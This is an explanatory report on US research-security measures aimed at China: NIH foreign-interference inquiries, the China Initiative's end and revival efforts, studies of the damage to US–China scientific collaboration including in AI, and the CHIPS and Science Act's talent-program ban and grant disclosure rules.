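Far more scientists lost their jobs through NIH inquiries than through the courts. The NIH is the main US funder of biomedical research, so few of these people worked on AI, but its methods would work on any grant recipient. The inquiries began before the China Initiative, though they are often treated as a branch of it. The agency started looking into foreign interference in 2016 and first contacted institutions in July 2018, four months before Sessions announced the initiative, according to *Foreign Interference in National Institutes of Health Funding and Grant Making Processes* (Lauer, 2021). Michael Lauer was then in charge of the agency's outside grants.

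The NIH wrote to the scientist's university or hospital, rather than the scientist, and asked it to check whether the scientist had hidden foreign jobs, grants or business interests. The institution compared its own records with what the NIH had found, then decided whether to discipline the scientist. Sometimes it also paid money back. Lauer stresses that these were compliance reviews, not government investigations, although the agency referred some cases to its parent department's inspector general.

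*Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases*, by Valdez, Runko and colleagues (2026) at the NIH, brings the figures up to June 12, 2026.

| | Early June 2021 | June 12, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists whose institutions the NIH had contacted | 214 | 273 |
| Cases involving China | Over 90% | 89% |
| Undisclosed grant support | 147 | 197 |
| Undisclosed talent-program awards or participation | 119 | 140 |
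| Left their jobs | 79 | 122 |
| Kept their jobs but lost access to NIH grants | 39 | 57 |
| Criminal convictions | 2 | 3 |

The 2021 cases were spread over 93 institutions. About 74 percent of the scientists in the 2026 count are recorded as Asian and 19 percent as white. The three scientists convicted were Lieber, Xiao-Jiang Li of Emory University and Song-Guo Zheng of Ohio State University. About 40 scientists left their jobs for every one convicted.

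Joint papers were part of the evidence. In half of the 273 cases, the concern first arose inside the NIH, where staff compared grant documents with published articles. Papers normally list their authors' affiliations and funders, so a professor who had left a Chinese grant off an NIH form might well have acknowledged it in a journal. In one of Lauer's anonymized examples, a scientist had been supported on five foreign grants in seven years and had cited foreign grants in several publications, but had mentioned none of them to the NIH. When the university asked, the scientist claimed to have let a former student use the scientist's name on an application, and never to have read it. The university found that the scientist had played a major part in writing the proposal and overseeing the work.

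Some of these cases were serious. In another of Lauer's examples, a scientist won an NIH grant, had the same proposal translated and collected a second grant for it abroad. The American medical school had to refund more than $1 million. Another scientist sent confidential grant applications to colleagues in China after promising not to share them. By 2026 the government had recovered or reached agreement on almost $39.6 million in 55 cases. It resolved 49 of them without the Justice Department.

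Valdez and colleagues report at least one serious violation in 86 percent of cases and no violation in less than 4 percent. These are the agency's own judgments, and the NIH counts an undisclosed grant as serious whatever the reason for the omission. Prosecutors in the criminal cases, unlike the NIH, had to prove to a jury that the scientist meant to deceive and that the omission could have affected a grant. Hu's case failed on the first point, and Chen's seems to have failed on the second. Biologists who resigned after a letter from the NIH never had the chance to demand such proof, and universities that depend on NIH money had good reason not to argue. Mervis (2023), in *Pall of Suspicion*, an investigation for the journal *Science*, describes universities that had praised Chinese-born professors for their ties to China and changed course after the emails arrived. By Mervis's account, the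 inquiries destroyed scores of careers.

The NIH inquiries continued after the China Initiative ended. New cases peaked in 2019, but 26 reviews were still open in June 2026. Institutions reported their own people in 65 of the 115 cases opened since 2020, compared with 20 of 158 in 2018 and 2019.

### The end of the initiative

Matthew Olsen, head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, announced the end of the China Initiative on February 23, 2022. In his speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he attributed the decision to complaints from civil rights groups that the program encouraged bias and warnings from academics that the grant cases were frightening scientists away from legitimate work. Roll Call's *Justice Department expands effort to tackle tech-enabled threats* (2022) noted that the department had recently lost high-profile cases against scientists,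 which Olsen did not mention.

Olsen maintained that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the department's actions, and did not concede that it had discriminated against anyone. In his account, the mistake was to group the cases under one name, which created a "harmful perception" that the department used a lower standard for conduct related to China or viewed people with family ties there differently. The department replaced the initiative with a broader strategy against hostile states, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

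The change in charging practice mattered more to researchers than the new name. The National Security Division in Washington would now actively supervise academic cases. It would weigh the evidence of intent and materiality, and ask whether a case had a real connection to national or economic security. The false statements law does not require such a connection, so prosecutors could now decline cases they might otherwise have charged. The division would also consider whether a civil or administrative penalty was enough, and would count it against prosecution if a researcher had voluntarily corrected earlier omissions and settled matters with the funding agency.

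Olsen's changes were a policy on how prosecutors use their discretion. Congress had not changed the law, so a later administration could drop the policy as easily as he had adopted it. Pending cases were not automatically dropped, and Tao's went to trial the following month. The Justice Department continued its work on espionage, hacking, export violations and trade secret theft as before.

### Whether it was worth having

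Defenders of the initiative point to the scale of Chinese espionage. House Republicans have called it a vital tool for prosecuting intellectual property theft backed by the Chinese government. In June 2020 FBI director Christopher Wray spoke of more than 2,000 active investigations that traced back to that government, compared with about a thousand in February. Lewis treats this as a marked increase, but the February figure covered only attempted theft of technology, so some of the difference may come from a wider definition. Supporters could also point to convictions. *DOJ Kills the China Initiative*, an article on the conservative news site The Michigan Star that criticized the program's end, cited Lieber's and eight others from 2021 that the department listed as successes.

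Lewis objects to organizing prosecutions around a country. Most crimes are defined by what a person did, but these cases were linked by China, and Lewis argues that this attached suspicion to anyone with a Chinese passport, ancestry or professional connection. Gorski and Toomey object more narrowly to the Hu and Tao cases, which they see as employment or administrative matters that prosecutors turned into crimes. Civil rights groups described similar fear among Asian Americans in an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2022).

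The two sides are partly talking about different cases. The critics have the stronger argument about professors. The government lost three of the four cases described above, and the NIH showed that an agency could deal with undisclosed grants without a criminal trial, though it did not always do so fairly. The defenders have a stronger argument about theft and hacking. But prosecutors had the Economic Espionage Act before 2018 and still have it, so the initiative added only priority and publicity. Even the Micron case, which Sessions used to open the initiative, had a mixed result. The Taiwanese company pleaded guilty in 2020, and a judge acquitted the Chinese one in 2024.

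### Attempts to bring it back

Congress has not revived the China Initiative. It came closest in September 2024, when the House voted 237 to 180 for a bill to create a "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party. *House Pushes to Resurrect China Initiative* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that 23 Democrats joined 214 Republicans in voting for the bill, and that the Biden White House opposed it. The bill did not become law (Citizens Count, *H R 1398 (2024)*).

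Supporters next tried to revive the program through the budget. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package whose accompanying report directed the Justice Department to restore the program's policies. Representative Tom Cole, a Republican from Oklahoma, defended this as necessary against Chinese technology theft, according to NextShark's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*. More than 1,000 academics and advocates campaigned against it, and the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026) reported in January that Congress had removed the language from both the bill and the report. The spending act became law without it on January 23, 2026.

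A new version of the 2024 bill is still before the House. Representative Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, introduced it in February 2025, describing Chinese spying as "economic warfare" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The House Judiciary Committee approved an amended text by 14 votes to 9 in March 2026, and the bill went on the House calendar on June 15, the latest action listed on the tracking site wtfvote.us. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

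The amended *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would make the program harder to abolish than the original, which Olsen ended with a speech. The new program would exist by law for six years, with its own resources, which the department could not normally merge with those of other programs. The attorney general would have to report on it to Congress every year, including on China's use of AI for espionage and trade secret theft. The bill repeats the 2018 goal of an enforcement strategy on "nontraditional collectors", including university researchers. It creates no new crime, so prosecutors would still have to prove intent and materiality in a grant case.

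Some lawyers think the China Initiative has already returned without its name. Samson (2026), in *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*, reports that Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, told a panel in June 2026 that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". Fisher added that most of the investigations had not yet led to charges. His remarks are therefore better evidence of renewed scrutiny than of a new wave of prosecutions. Nobody has published a count of these investigations to compare with the one from 2021.

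## What the investigations did to joint research

The China Initiative and the NIH inquiries together reached a few hundred people. Economists and political scientists have since measured losses across much larger groups, mostly scientists nobody had accused of anything. Their estimates vary a good deal, and none is for AI alone.

Most of this research uses a method called difference-in-differences. For example, a university could study how the investigations affected ten of its laboratories with Chinese partners by comparing them with ten whose partners are in Europe.

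| | Papers a year before the investigations | Papers a year afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories with Chinese partners | 20 | 22 | +2 |
| Laboratories with European partners | 15 | 20 | +5 |

The laboratories with Chinese partners went from 20 papers a year before the investigations to 22 after them, while the laboratories with European partners gained five. If those with Chinese partners would also have gained five without the investigations, they would now be publishing 25 papers a year, so the investigations reduced their output by three.

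The estimate assumes that the two groups would have continued to follow similar trends without the investigations. Researchers can check whether the trends were similar beforehand, but not whether they would have stayed similar. The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general boom in publishing, but not of anything that influenced only one. The pandemic is the obvious concern, because if it disrupted work with China for longer than work with Europe, it accounts for some of the three missing papers.

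### American scientists with partners in China

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, studied life scientists because most NIH funding goes to them. They identified 35,140 lead scientists in the United States who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group was 78,086 lead scientists who had foreign co-authors in that period but none in China. They followed both groups' publications from 2015 to 2021, treating 2019 as the first year the investigations could have had an effect.

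The scientists with Chinese ties went on to publish about 2 percent fewer biomedical papers than the comparison predicted. They had averaged 5.9 a year, so this is roughly one paper lost every eight years. Citations fell in both groups because recent papers have had less time to collect them, but they fell by about an additional 10 percent among the scientists with Chinese ties. These scientists did not make up for the lost work with China by working more with other countries.

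The citation figure is hard to interpret because Jia and colleagues cannot tell whether the papers got worse or other scientists became reluctant to cite them. Citations could fall because a scientist lost an excellent partner in Shanghai or because colleagues in Boston avoided that scientist.

The paper gives two reasons to doubt that the pandemic caused the losses. First, an earlier version, *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (2022), found that the effect was already significant in 2019. This is weaker evidence for citations than for the number of papers, since papers published in 2019 collected many of their citations during the pandemic. Second, the losses were larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and in fields with more US–China work. Closed borders could explain the larger losses in fields with more US–China work, but there is no obvious reason why the pandemic's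 effects should follow NIH funding. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) also dates the fall in US–China papers to 2019, and finds that it was sharper than any fall in China's papers with the European Union.

Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, most of whom had worked with Chinese institutions or planned to. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of them had all but closed the laboratory. Others had not been investigated but felt they had to choose between federal money and their Chinese partners, because any mistake in reporting a partnership might bring intense scrutiny. Some had relied on equipment in China or recruited graduate students through their partners there. Several had changed the direction of their research.

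Changes of direction also show up in data on science as a whole. In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied US-based scientists in all technical fields who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013. They matched 6,926 of them with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign partners were all in other countries. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese ties received 17.5 percent less federal research money a year than the comparison group. A larger share of them also stopped publishing. At the end of 2021, 92 percent were still active, compared with 95 percent of the comparison group.

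From 2019 the scientists with Chinese ties also moved further from their usual topics. Li, Ma and colleagues measured this by how much the mix of journals in a scientist's references changed from one five-year period to the next. They mention that Gang Chen, the MIT professor whose case the government dropped, moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics. Scientists who stayed with their old topics lost federal funding relative to the comparison group, while those who switched did not. Switching may not explain the difference, because scientists decided for themselves whether to switch, and those with the best prospects elsewhere may have been the most willing. In the fields that lost the most scientists, switching was associated with larger funding losses.

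Grant records cannot show whether these scientists had stopped applying or were being turned down, but there is some evidence for both. In a survey discussed below, many scientists of Chinese descent said they avoided applying. Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, tested the second possibility by asking US policymakers and scientists to judge research proposals that were identical except for whether a key collaborator was based in China or Germany. Both groups were less willing to support the proposals with a partner in China, and more inclined to attach conditions when they did.

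### Researchers and students of Chinese descent

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) compared researchers by ethnicity, which software inferred from their names, rather than by whom they had worked with. It used publication records and résumés that researchers had posted on the website ORCID. The data end in 2019, so the pandemic cannot have affected the results.

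The latest version, from May 2025, estimates that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8 to 11 percent less productive than other researchers there, and 10 percent more likely to stop publishing. An earlier draft estimated a productivity loss of 2 to 6 percent. Researchers in the sample published slightly less than one paper a year on average, so even the higher estimate amounts to about a tenth of a paper a year.

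The effects on students may matter more in the long run. Relative to other students, ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enter a US doctoral program, a drop of 3.5 percentage points. Among those who had studied at top-ranked universities, the drop was 5.7 points. Ethnically Chinese students were no more likely than before to enroll in China, but many went to Britain, Canada, Australia or other English-speaking countries instead. Flynn and colleagues estimate that the United States lost about 5,760 Chinese doctoral students in this way between 2016 and 2019. Those who did come were 4 percent less likely to take their first job in the United States after graduating.

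These figures depend on who posts a résumé on ORCID, and its users tend to publish more than other researchers. A more serious problem for judging the investigations is that Flynn and colleagues count from 2016, and many of the changes began around then, well before the China Initiative. They therefore measured the effect of worsening relations in general, including the rhetoric of Donald Trump's first presidential campaign, and the investigations can account for only part of it.

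Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent working in the United States for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). According to the paper's 2022 preprint, 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers, 65 percent were worried about working with people in China, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 percent said they now avoided applying for them.

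The survey used a convenience sample, meaning that the researchers questioned whoever they could reach instead of drawing names at random. People who felt threatened were probably more likely to answer, and the researchers acknowledge in the preprint that the results may exaggerate the fear. The percentages therefore can't be applied to all Chinese American scientists, but the responses do show that at least several hundred people felt this way, more than ever faced charges.

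Xie and colleagues used the affiliations on scientists' papers to track how many left the United States. Departures of China-born scientists rose by 75 percent after the China Initiative began, according to Stanford SCCEI, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. This part of the work had no comparison group. Departures had been rising for years, and Chinese universities were growing fast and recruiting abroad, so some of these scientists would have left anyway. Jia and colleagues, who did have a comparison group, found some evidence that life scientists with Chinese ties became more likely to leave the United States after 2018, but too few moved to make much difference to the study's results on publications.

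### Researchers in China

The investigations also affected collaborators in China. *Scientific Isolation* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) followed researchers in China from 2013 to 2021. It compared 23,662 who had worked closely with Americans but not Europeans to 17,858 who had worked closely with Europeans but not Americans. It assigned researchers to these groups based on the papers they wrote between 2008 and 2012.

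The researchers with American ties wrote fewer papers with US co-authors after 2018, and did not find equally accomplished partners to replace them. Citations to their work fell by 6 percent relative to the comparison group, and the number of their papers in leading journals fell by about 9 percent. The losses were greatest among the most productive researchers, in fields that Americans dominated, and where the American co-author had played a leading role.

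Aghion and colleagues found that when a Chinese scientist lost an American co-author, the loss in output was about four times the American's share of the work. On a team of four with one American, that share is a quarter of a paper, so the loss is about one paper, as if the whole paper would not have existed without the American. One might have expected a loss equal to the American's share, or less if someone else could do the work. The larger loss is what one would expect if partners bring know-how that nobody can get from reading their publications.

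Flynn and colleagues compared researchers in China who had mostly cited American work with those who had mostly cited British work. After 2016, scientists in China began to cite American research less, especially recent and influential papers, but the output of those who had relied on it barely fell. Losing an American colleague seems to have hurt Chinese scientists more than drawing less on American papers. But the two studies cover different people, and Flynn and colleagues' data end only a year after the China Initiative began, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

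The overall loss to Chinese science is very uncertain. Aghion and colleagues estimate that, without the fall in US collaboration, Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. They call the total effect on Chinese research modest because they put the loss at only 4 percent of all papers and China's output kept growing, but 12,000 top papers a year is still a large loss. The figure comes from a rough calculation that applies results from the researchers most dependent on Americans to everyone else, many of whom could presumably replace a lost partner more easily.

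The estimate for individual researchers is not very stable either. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors* (2024), a draft of the same paper from eleven months earlier, put the fall in citations at 13 percent, more than twice the current figure. Aghion and colleagues also note that Li and Wang (2024) used a similar design and found a considerably smaller effect. Flynn and colleagues' estimate rose between drafts while Aghion and colleagues' fell, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

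A similar shock would probably hurt China less today. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) traces the scientific research behind Chinese patents. The share that came from China rose from 1 percent in 2000 to 26 percent in 2025, and overtook the American share in 2021. Patents differ from research papers, but it would be surprising if Chinese scientists had become more self-reliant in only one of them.

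### Deterrence beyond the people targeted

Most of the academic cases were about undisclosed jobs and funding, so a professor who had declared everything could lawfully have kept working with the same people in China, and one who had not could have corrected the forms. Many scientists ended their collaborations instead. Aghion and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of 1,949 researchers at top US universities. Of those who had recently done research involving China, 16 percent had ended or suspended a collaboration there early. The most common reason, given by 61 percent, was to distance themselves from collaborators in China because of the China Initiative.

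This is a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful conduct for fear of being punished. Jia and colleagues found that scientists at universities with publicly reported investigations fared no worse than those elsewhere, so the damage did not depend on having a colleague under investigation. In Flynn and colleagues' data, the effects extended to ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries, to people with no professional ties to China and to researchers with Chinese surnames but non-Chinese given names, who were probably American. Few people in these groups had anything to disclose. Chinese students' applications and enrollment also fell more in Republican-leaning states, although federal investigators had the same powers everywhere.

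Monica Bertagnolli, then director of the NIH, acknowledged in 2024 that US government action against China had unintentionally created a "difficult climate" for Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*, a column in a medical journal.

Someone who wants American scientists to work less with China may see these effects as a success. The studies can't settle whether that view is right, because they measure the harm the investigations did and not what they prevented. Nobody has estimated how many secrets stayed in the United States, or how many professors declared a second salary they would otherwise have hidden. But even as deterrence, the investigations were poorly targeted, because they led people to change partners, topics and even countries when the offense was leaving information off a form.

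The investigations may also have been partly self-defeating. Disclosure rules apply to people who hold federal grants. Some scientists whom Jia and colleagues interviewed had considered no longer applying for these grants in order to keep a Chinese partner. A scientist who does this no longer has to tell a funding agency about that partner, so the government knows less about the joint work than it did before.

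Most of the data end in 2021 or earlier, so it is unknown whether ending the China Initiative in 2022 restored any of these partnerships.

### What carries over to AI

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how the investigations affected AI researchers in particular. Flynn et al. and Aghion et al. both include computer science but pool it with ten or more other fields.

The closest evidence comes from Li, Ma and colleagues, who found that the scientists with Chinese ties who stopped publishing were concentrated in fields at the center of US–China competition, including engineering and computing. They counted someone as having left after three years without a publication. In most sciences, such a gap probably means the end of a research career, but in computing it may mean a well-paid job at a company that doesn't publish its results. The comparison group corrects for this only if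 its members moved to such companies at the same rate as the scientists with Chinese ties.

Computer scientists also seem to have been unusually afraid. In their preprint, Xie and colleagues report more fear among engineering and computer science faculty than among faculty in other fields. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024), a study of computer science professors of Chinese descent, states that computer science researchers were the most likely to feel insecure and unwelcome, but it takes this from the same survey, so it is not independent confirmation.

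Fear did not lead to a mass departure. According to the preprint, 196 engineers and computer scientists of Chinese descent moved from the United States to China in 2018, and 298 did in 2021. That is an increase of about half, but from a small base. Most of the Chinese AI researchers whom the Carnegie Endowment followed stayed in the United States.

There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect in machine learning than in biology. Much machine-learning research takes place in companies, which don't need federal grants. Some scientists interviewed by Jia and colleagues lost access to laboratories and machines in China that they needed for their work. But a machine-learning group that loses a Chinese partner can usually run the same code on other computers. The number of joint AI papers also kept growing for longer than in most other fields. That does not rule out an effect, because the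 number might have grown faster without the investigations, just as the laboratories in the invented example published more papers and still lost three.

Jia and colleagues found that the fall in citations was more strongly associated with a field's share of US–China papers than with its dependence on NIH funding. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of US–China papers went with an additional fall of 6 percentage points, compared with 2.7 points for dependence on NIH funding. If this pattern holds outside the life sciences, a field with little government funding could still suffer badly because many of its researchers had Chinese partners, as is the case in AI.

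The investigations may affect AI research more through its students than through its grants. Many AI researchers earned their first degree in China, and the fall in doctoral enrollment that Flynn and colleagues found was largest among graduates of the best universities. If a student goes to Toronto instead of Pittsburgh, the American group loses a researcher and perhaps a future collaborator in China.

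The studies' data are also a poor fit for machine learning. Jia and colleagues relied mainly on a biomedical database, and Aghion and colleagues' count of papers in top journals would miss work that appeared only at NeurIPS or another conference. All three studies that sorted scientists by their past co-authors used papers from 2014 or earlier, so they leave out researchers who first published after that, including many who work in AI today.

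## The CHIPS and Science Act's talent-program ban and the funders' disclosure rules

The case against Gang Chen failed partly because the Energy Department's forms did not require the information that prosecutors accused him of omitting. Few grant applicants could use that defense today, because standard federal forms now list the positions and funding that researchers must report. The CHIPS and Science Act, which became law on August 9, 2022, also bars federally funded researchers from some arrangements with China.

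The research security sections of the CHIPS and Science Act apply to research awards from any federal agency that spends over $100 million a year on outside research, under the definitions in the U.S. Code's *Research and Development, Competition, and Innovation* (2023). All the main federal funders of AI research meet this threshold.

### What makes a talent program malign

Many countries run programs to attract scientists from abroad, and Charles Lieber's contract in Wuhan came from one of them. White House guidelines from February 2024 define such programs broadly. The definition, which the University of California's *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* reproduces, covers any position or activity for which a foreign government or an organization based abroad compensates an individual. The guidelines exempt sabbaticals and visiting posts that don't conflict with the funding agency's interests,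 and prizes such as the Nobel, according to the University of Arkansas' *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs*.

Under the U.S. Code, employees of the funding agencies may not join any foreign talent program. Professors with grants may join one if they disclose the contract, unless the program is malign.

The U.S. Code defines a malign program as one that provides compensation from abroad, involves one of nine listed kinds of conduct or contract terms, and has a sponsor linked to a country of concern. Those countries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the secretary of state can add others.

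Compensation means much more than a salary. It includes research funding, promises of future pay, free foreign travel, honorific titles and career advancement opportunities. In return, the researcher must do or accept at least one of the following:

1. Transferring, without authorization, nonpublic information or materials that a US organization owns or that a federal award helped to produce
2. Having to recruit other researchers or trainees into the program
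3. Setting up a laboratory or company, or taking a post, in violation of the terms of a federal award
4. Being unable to leave the contract except in extraordinary circumstances
5. Having less capacity to carry out a federal award, or having to do work that substantially duplicates it
6. Having to apply for and win grants from the sponsoring government, with the foreign organization as the recipient
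7. Having to leave the home institution or the US funder out of acknowledgments, against their rules
8. Having to hide the arrangement from the funder or the employer
9. Having a conflict of interest or commitment that violates the terms of the award

Most people would call it misconduct to pass on unpublished data or agree to hide a contract. A requirement to win Chinese grants is closer to the terms of an ordinary joint appointment, since universities in most countries expect professors to bring in money.

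Some of the nine conditions depend on the terms of the federal award, so a funder can widen the ban by changing its terms, without new legislation. If an agency's terms forbade posts at certain Chinese universities, a professor who accepted a title from one of them would arguably also be in a malign program.

The sponsor can be any organization based in a country of concern, such as a private company in Shenzhen, even if the government has no role in the arrangement. The definition also covers sponsors on the Section 1286 list, but this currently adds little because every institution on the latest version is in a country of concern.

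A researcher who receives something from a Chinese university will thus usually meet the tests for compensation and sponsorship. Whether the ban applies then depends on what the contract requires in return.

### Whether co-authorship counts

Writing a paper with a colleague in China does not, in itself, make an American researcher part of a malign program. Co-authors don't normally pay each other. Even if an extra publication counted as a "career advancement opportunity", the definition would apply only if the Chinese side provided it in exchange for one of the nine listed things, such as unauthorized access to unpublished data.

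The Act also explicitly protects some international work. Under the U.S. Code, an agency's policy on malign programs may not prohibit researchers from publishing or presenting scientific information that no other law controls. It may not bar them from attending international conferences, taking part in research projects that involve "open and reciprocal exchange of scientific information", advising foreign students or writing recommendations for them.

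This protection does not apply if the activity is funded, organized or managed by an institution or talent program on the Section 1286 lists. A listed university that employs one of a paper's authors has probably paid for some of the research, so many joint papers with listed universities could lose the protection. Losing it would not make them illegal. An agency could prohibit them in its policy on malign programs, but the Act does not require it to, and the definition of a malign program would still not cover unpaid co-authorship.

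The protection also applies only to the policies that agencies adopt to carry out this part of the Act, and does not limit their other powers over grants. It therefore does little to stop the bans on funded work with listed institutions that the Defense Department and NSF have since adopted or announced, or the NIH's conditions on foreign co-authors.

### Who certifies, and what happens on breach

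Senior/key personnel must certify, when they apply for a grant and every year while it lasts, that they are not in a malign program. Their university must certify that it has told them about the requirement and that they have complied. The Act gave agencies until August 2024 to put these requirements in place, and the requirements do not apply to awards that researchers applied for before an agency adopted its policy.

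NIH's version of the federal *Current and Pending (Other) Support Common Form* says that senior/key personnel do not typically include graduate students. A doctoral student may therefore write most of the code for a project without certifying anything.

The certification also covers only current participation. A professor who left a malign program last month can truthfully sign it, although a funder may still count the earlier contract as a risk. In July 2026, officials from the main funders explained their rules at a House committee hearing. The NIH's testimony, *Protecting American Innovation* (Valdez, 2026), describes active participation in a malign program as the only factor that automatically disqualifies an applicant. NIH staff judge all other foreign ties case by case.

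The Act's research security sections contain no fine or criminal penalty of their own. Their main sanction is to bar the agency from funding a proposal if any of the senior/key personnel is in a malign program. Universities must also keep such people off existing federal projects as far as practicable.

Agencies can also demand copies of a researcher's foreign contracts. If a contract interferes with or duplicates the funded work, the agency may remove the researcher, cut the funding or terminate the award. The Act requires the agency to prove its allegations by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning they are more likely true than not. Where practicable, the researcher must also have a chance to respond and appeal before a final decision.

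In practice, that chance may depend on the researcher's employer. In interviews for *Research Security* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), some university and civil society representatives said that institutions may put their relationship with a funder ahead of defending a professor. NIH officials said that researchers could appeal without their institution but that nobody ever had.

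*Protecting American Innovation* (Keiser, 2026) reports that NSF has terminated 20 awards and suspended 72 after referrals from its inspector general. NSF has also imposed 16 government-wide debarments or voluntary exclusions, which keep a person from receiving awards from any agency. Keiser doesn't separate breaches of the talent-program ban from other violations, so these figures don't show how often people have broken it.

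### What universities have to do

Senior/key personnel must complete research security training in the year before they apply for a grant, and their university must certify that they have. The training covers cybersecurity, foreign travel, disclosure and conflicts of commitment. The Act gave agencies until August 2023 to require the training. NSF and the Energy Department already do, but the NIH began only on May 25, 2026, and NASA on August 5, 2026, according to the University of Maine's *Training for Research Security*.

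Universities with NSF funding must also report foreign gifts and contracts worth more than $50,000 to the agency every year. This requirement is separate from individual professors' disclosures and covers money unrelated to federal projects. NSF also prohibits universities from keeping contracts with Confucius Institutes, the language and culture centers that China sponsors on foreign campuses.

One section of the Act was a precursor to the list-based bans. It bars companies on the Section 1260H list from receiving or taking part in awards from NSF's technology directorate, and from two other programs that support regional technology hubs and manufacturing. This was a narrow exception, since a 1260H listing generally had no direct effect on research.

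According to COGR, an association of research universities, the White House also requires institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding to run a research security program. The program must cover cybersecurity, travel, training and export controls. NSF is leading work by 14 departments and agencies on a single certification that all of them would accept. That work was still going on in October 2026, when GAO published a second audit, also called *Research Security*, on the NIH. By then the NIH had implemented 14 of the 15 federal requirements that GAO checked, all except the one for research security programs.

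### The memorandum and the Common Forms

The disclosure system predates the CHIPS and Science Act and goes back to National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which Donald Trump issued in January 2021. According to AAU, the memorandum grew out of the work of an interagency group that Congress had ordered the White House to set up. It directed funders to collect information on researchers' affiliations, outside support and foreign talent programs, when researchers apply and during the award. It also directed funders to standardize their forms and impose consequences on researchers who leave information out.

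The standard documents, called the Common Forms, appeared in November 2023. By August 2025, NSF, NASA, the Energy Department and the Defense Department had adopted them. The NIH has required them since January 25, 2026, and its system began rejecting applications on the wrong forms in February, according to UConn. University officials told GAO that the forms had made disclosure clearer and reduced the work it required.

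A researcher starts with the biographical sketch, which lists titled academic, professional and institutional appointments, whether paid or unpaid, full-time or part-time. An honorary professorship in Shanghai therefore belongs there even if the researcher has never visited.

The other form, for current and pending support (also called other support), lists every research project the researcher is working on or seeking money for, whatever the source. For each project, the researcher names the funder and states the amount, where the work happens and how many months a year they will spend on it, even if the time is unpaid. The researcher must also describe any overlap with the new proposal.

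Researchers must also use the form to report consulting that involves doing research, or that relates to their own research and could affect their funding or time. They must report any consulting contract that requires them to conceal ties to the client.

In-kind contributions are support other than money, such as equipment, laboratory space, data sets and the work of students or employees. Researchers must report an in-kind contribution if it is worth at least $5,000 and takes up some of their time. A visiting student whose stipend a Chinese university pays would presumably count, since supervising students takes time. Materials for the proposed project itself go in the application's facilities and equipment section instead, according to Kansas State University (2023).

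Researchers must also report contracts with foreign talent programs that are not malign, and any money they receive from such a program through an intermediary. They then certify that their disclosures are current, accurate and complete, that they are not in a malign program, and that they have done the training. The NIH estimates that the support form takes two hours on average.

### How the funders check

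Honest disclosure does not guarantee a grant. GAO distinguishes between punishing researchers who hide a relationship and reducing the risk from one they have disclosed. To reduce that risk, an agency may require the university to replace a researcher who has large financial interests in Chinese companies, even if the researcher disclosed them.

The funders use the same forms but check them differently. Most of the details below come from GAO's January 2026 audit.

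| Funder | How it checks disclosures | What else applicants may face | Weakness according to GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | Compares them with public and commercial data | A security review in selected fields | Had not fully written down how it deals with disclosed risks |
| NIH | Generally looks at outside sources only after an allegation | Submitting copies of foreign contracts, with translations; prior approval for some foreign work | May miss ties that researchers leave out or don't have to report |
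| Energy Department | Reviews applications and monitors projects until they end | Reporting up to ten years of past ties in higher-risk fields | Had only an interim process for dealing with undisclosed ties |
| Defense Department | Compares them with public and commercial data | A second review if the first finds a risk factor | Had only a draft policy on undisclosed ties |

The Energy Department examines a researcher's partners more directly than other funders do. *Protecting American Innovation* (Ison, 2026) reports that the department's reviewers consider ties to foreign collaborators who have military connections or appear on restricted-entity lists. A co-author can therefore count against an application to the department even if the joint work is unpaid and legal.

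The NIH uses outside information the least. It doesn't require researchers to disclose all their past affiliations, and it seldom checks what they report unless somebody complains. GAO points out that people who are hiding a foreign job are unlikely to disclose it. The NIH has received more than 700 allegations since 2018, and well over half led to nothing.

NSF's security review is called Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST). Staff look at the applicants' current appointments, signs that they have left something out, and national security concerns the research might raise. If they find a problem, they can ask the university for more information. A team of five or six people from across NSF then decides whether the project needs a plan to reduce the risk, which might include more training, travel restrictions or the removal of a researcher.

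TRUST is unusual because the third part of its review allows the subject of the research to matter as well as the people. In principle, NSF could use this part to examine self-improvement research more closely than other work on AI. So far, TRUST has covered only quantum information science, from fiscal year 2025, and many programs in the technology directorate, from 2026. NSF expects to add other critical research programs from late in fiscal year 2027 if it has the resources. NSF has traditionally funded much academic machine learning through its computer science directorate, which TRUST does not yet cover.

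In January 2026 NSF had not specified which risks would count in TRUST, how serious they had to be or what rights a researcher would have in response. Officials told GAO that they were reducing risks case by case and would set out these rules after the pilot. GAO recommended that NSF document its process, and suggested that even interim rules would help. Without rules, a researcher with a declared post in China can hardly know what to expect.

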